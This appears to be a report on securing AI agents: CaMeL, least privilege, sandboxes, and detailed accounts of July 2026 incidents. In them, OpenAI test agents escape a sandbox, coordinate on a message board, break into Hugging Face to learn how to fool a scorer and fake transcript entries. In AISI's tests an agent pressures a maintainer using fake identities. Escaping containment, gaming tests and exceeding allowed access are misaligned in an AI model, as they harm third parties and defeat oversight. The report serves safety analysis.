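CaMeL needs tools with clear meanings. A policy can restrict who receives an email because the send_email tool takes a recipient as an input. Some agents instead operate a computer as a person does, by moving a pointer and typing. A rule about clicking a certain point on the screen would be meaningless, since the same click might open a menu or send the budget to a stranger. Planning in advance is also difficult, because the agent usually has to look at the screen, including any untrusted text on it, to decide where to click next.

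Christodorescu and colleagues point to ceLLMate, a system for agents that use a web browser, as a partial answer. An agent's clicks can change something on a website only if the browser sends the site a request, and that request has a definite meaning, such as posting a comment. ceLLMate applies its policies to these requests. It relies on website developers to explain what their requests mean, and nobody has yet found a reliable way to derive the right policy from a user's instructions. ceLLMate limits what the agent can do on a website but does not keep untrusted text away from the model that plans.

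### Least privilege for agents

Both designs apply least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its current task needs. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* lists this rule first among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents, and calls it one of the clearest areas of emerging agreement. It says that an agent's permissions should change as its task does, rather than stay limited to a short list fixed at the start, and that the agent should need explicit authorisation for anything beyond them. For example, an assistant would lose access to the budget file after sending it to Bob.

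The *Consensus* recommends that developers tie permissions to the current task instead of giving an agent a permanent set, check each tool call before it runs and limit how often an agent can make calls. Organisations that deploy agents should decide which actions need fresh approval and avoid giving an agent broad access to the computer it runs on. Cloud companies should supply isolated environments with restricted files and networks. None of this is yet an enforceable regulation, according to the *Consensus*, and with open-source agents much of it depends on whoever installs them.

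Common practice is well behind CaMeL. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, and three similar agents. All four put trusted and untrusted text into the same model context, which CaMeL was designed to avoid. They also enforced limits on file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who compromised that code might be able to get around the limits.

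A sandbox is the more familiar way to confine an agent, but a single sandbox around the whole assistant would not protect the budget file. The task requires access to the file, the email and the network, so the sandbox has to allow all three. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) therefore divides a task into stages and has the operating system confine each one separately. The stage that reads the email has no network access, which is given only to a stage that never sees the email. Each confined process takes only about five milliseconds longer to start. This separation still fails if agents escape the sandbox, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face.

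## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: containment that failed

A sandbox lets an agent run any code but limits what that code can reach. Programs must go through the operating system to open files, connect to a network or start other programs. Inside a sandbox, the agent has its own set of files and can't see any others. The sandbox blocks the agent's network connections or allows them only to a short list of addresses. The agent can start other programs within limits on memory and processing time, but it can't see or interfere with programs outside the sandbox.

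Some sandboxes are containers, which start quickly but share one operating system with everything else on the machine, so a flaw in that system may let an agent out. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own operating system. An agent that takes over that system still has to get past the software that runs the virtual machine.

Either design works only if it covers every route to the outside, including indirect ones. This is hard because an agent that can reach nothing is not much use. For example, a coding agent often needs to install software packages, so its operators may let it contact an in-house package service. If that service can fetch files from the internet, the agent's isolation depends on the security of the service as well as the sandbox.

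### The limits that were meant to hold

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to use one specified flaw to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of text called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its products.

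Several other limits were meant to contain the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents worked in sandboxes without internet access, could use a shared package service only to install software, and were supposed to work separately. OpenAI had tested this sandbox, but the agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package service.

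Most of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and did not intend to release. Training had also rewarded some bad behavior. In one task, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward. OpenAI later reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as the run went on.

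ExploitGym gave such a model plenty of reason to look for another way to pass. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

### Missed warnings

The agents had been getting around these limits for two months. In May, during training, they began leaving notes for one another in the package service. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several occasions when staff noticed something wrong.

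| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using the message board, and there were cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage apparently did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network, and staff traced this to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
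| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of the package service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the known route and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and linked it to the Hugging Face break-in the next day |

Some staff knew about the message board by 27 June, but the people in charge on 5 July did not understand the problem and treated it as a fault in one service. Rebuilding the service erased the board, but agents were back on the internet a few minutes after midnight on 8 July.

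### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at its offices examining the agents' behaviour. Two work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

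On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible left a request for help in the rebuilt package service. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had joined, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. They shared files, divided up the work and appointed coordinators. Some took risks that could ruin their own attempts at the task in order to find out something useful to the others.

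On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them to the board. The break-in began early the next morning, and about 700 agents eventually took part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined. OpenAI found that the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the processes that handle its datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories.

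Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest the following day. KQED reports that it did so on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its test.

A sandbox that is secure enough for one agent may be far too weak for thousands. If each agent independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, one agent would almost certainly stay inside, but the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents got out would be about 86%. The message board made this worse, since an agent that found a route could tell all the others.

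### Cheating a check that did not exist

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI would score their work. They had quickly worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could produce the correct flag without breaking into the target program. But they had read the paper about the test and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They hoped Hugging Face held code or records of earlier runs that would help them fool this check.

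Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, including about 60 for which this was the main motive. About 30 others mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of their analysis, although it was one of the models involved in the attack. Still, the agents' own messages support the overall findings.

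OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had worked out.

The agents knew that Hugging Face was off limits. One noted that attacking it was outside the task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

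This was misaligned behaviour, because nobody had told the agents to break into another company. They did it to pass a test, not out of a hidden ambition to gain power. The test's designers had unintentionally included tasks that were impossible to pass honestly.

### The monitor that was not running

OpenAI had been using chain-of-thought monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on this evaluation. OpenAI says the system it had in place by late August would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

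The timing makes this plausible. In OpenAI's timeline, the agents reached the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and first extracted data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, more than 76 hours later. They found the credentials only 19 hours before the breach, so an earlier alert would have had to come from something else, such as the forbidden internet access or the message board. The agents were open about both. When one found the board, it wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Wijk and colleagues also found that agents who wanted to falsify the record of their actions showed no interest in disguising their reasoning.

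However, for its investigation, OpenAI had made its monitoring better at recognising the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. The monitor's success on that same incident is therefore weak evidence of how the July version would have performed. OpenAI also did not give a false-alarm rate in its statement. With so many agents cheating in less serious ways, staff might have had many alerts to sort through. The outside investigators did not check OpenAI's claim because its safeguards were outside the scope of their work.

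One possible complication is that the investigators found faked commands or results in at least 96 of the transcripts. Agents had inserted them to see whether they could mislead the scorer, and all the examples were small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the fakes in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless the monitors use different records. The agents' preparations were still visible, so a monitor could have noticed that an agent was planning to fake something, even if it could not trust the entries that followed.

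A chain-of-thought monitor would probably have raised an alarm in time, but I am much less certain that the alarm would have prevented the break-in, because staff might not have acted on it. Although Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) criticises OpenAI's monitoring for failing to alert the researchers running the evaluation, a security tool did alert staff on 27 June. They correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym and let it continue. A chain-of-thought monitor would have given them a clearer account of what the agents were trying to do, which might have changed that decision.

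### A test with internet access switched on

Later the same month, the UK's AISI also had an incident, which it describes in its *Incident Report*. AISI was testing seven models on simulated company networks. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters.

In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created fake identities to pressure one of them into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

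OpenAI's agents had to defeat a restriction to reach the internet, whereas Mythos 5 had permission to go online. The sandbox protected AISI's own systems, and no agent tried to break out of it, but it could not protect anyone else on the internet from the agents. AISI had once considered this risk acceptable and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

Impossible tasks may have contributed here too. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the task. But agents also went beyond the task in runs with correct instructions, so the mistake doesn't explain everything. When AISI published its report, it could not yet say to what extent the agent had believed it was in a fictional test.

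AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, but its general security monitoring detected suspicious traffic on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began. Staff then stopped every run within an hour, as OpenAI's staff could have done on 27 June.

Anthropic has disclosed four other incidents in which the mistake was simpler. An outside partner had built cybersecurity tests in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The restriction existed only in the instructions, and testing the connection before each run could have revealed the problem.

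### Would other restrictions have helped?

Filtering cyber knowledge out of the training data, or removing it from the model after training, might well have prevented both attacks. It would also have made the tests pointless, because OpenAI and AISI wanted to know how much damage a fully capable model could do. Storing the knowledge in a removable module would not have solved this problem, since the evaluators would have had to test the model with the module attached.

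Filters that block cyberattacks have a similar problem. OpenAI says its production filters would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe, but the agents had been assigned that work. The test needed a restriction that let an agent attack its assigned target but not Hugging Face.

OpenAI already had something closer to this in its coding product, where a second model reviews actions that require extra permissions. In preliminary experiments on records of the incident, this reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. If a reviewer were told which target was allowed, it could in principle work during a cyber test without blocking the test. It might still make mistakes when thousands of agents kept looking for ways past it.

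Better instructions might have helped as well. When OpenAI repeated the evaluation with the instructions and surrounding software from its products, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. But 1% of 700 attacking agents is still seven, and it took only one to find the credentials. The original instructions had also already told the agents to use only the specified flaw.

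Least privilege would have limited some of the damage, but it would not have prevented the message board. Wijk and colleagues note that the agents could post messages with the minimum permissions needed to install packages. To stop the messages, OpenAI would have had to give each agent a separate copy of the service or remove the service, as it did after the attack.

The evaluators could not remove the models' cyber skill, so they had to rely on containing and monitoring the agents. OpenAI's containment failed, and its best monitor was switched off. AISI had chosen not to restrict internet access, so it had only general monitoring.

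### What changed afterwards

OpenAI now requires high-risk code written by models to run inside virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network controls. It has also barred high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, directly or indirectly, except through a tightly controlled service that supplies stored copies of web content. If agents take over one service, the remaining controls should still contain them. This design is better than relying on each service to be free of flaws, but tests by equally capable agents are needed to show how much better it is.

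OpenAI also requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses what went wrong on 27 June, when the evaluation kept running by default. OpenAI is also working on stopping evaluations automatically if nobody responds. But these monitors depend on models writing down their plans as freely as the agents did in July, and GPT-6 Astra writes down less.

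The company locked away the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. AISI is adding finer network controls to its cyber tests and monitoring that can block an action during a test. It now requires staff to justify giving an agent internet access and is adding checks that each task can be solved as intended.

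State governments started their own inquiries. In August, several states wrote to OpenAI demanding transparency and accountability, according to the Alabama Attorney General (2026), who then issued a subpoena over what the office called a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". California sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI may argue that nobody could have foreseen the specific flaws its agents exploited. It will have more trouble explaining the alerts in May and June, because it has written that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".
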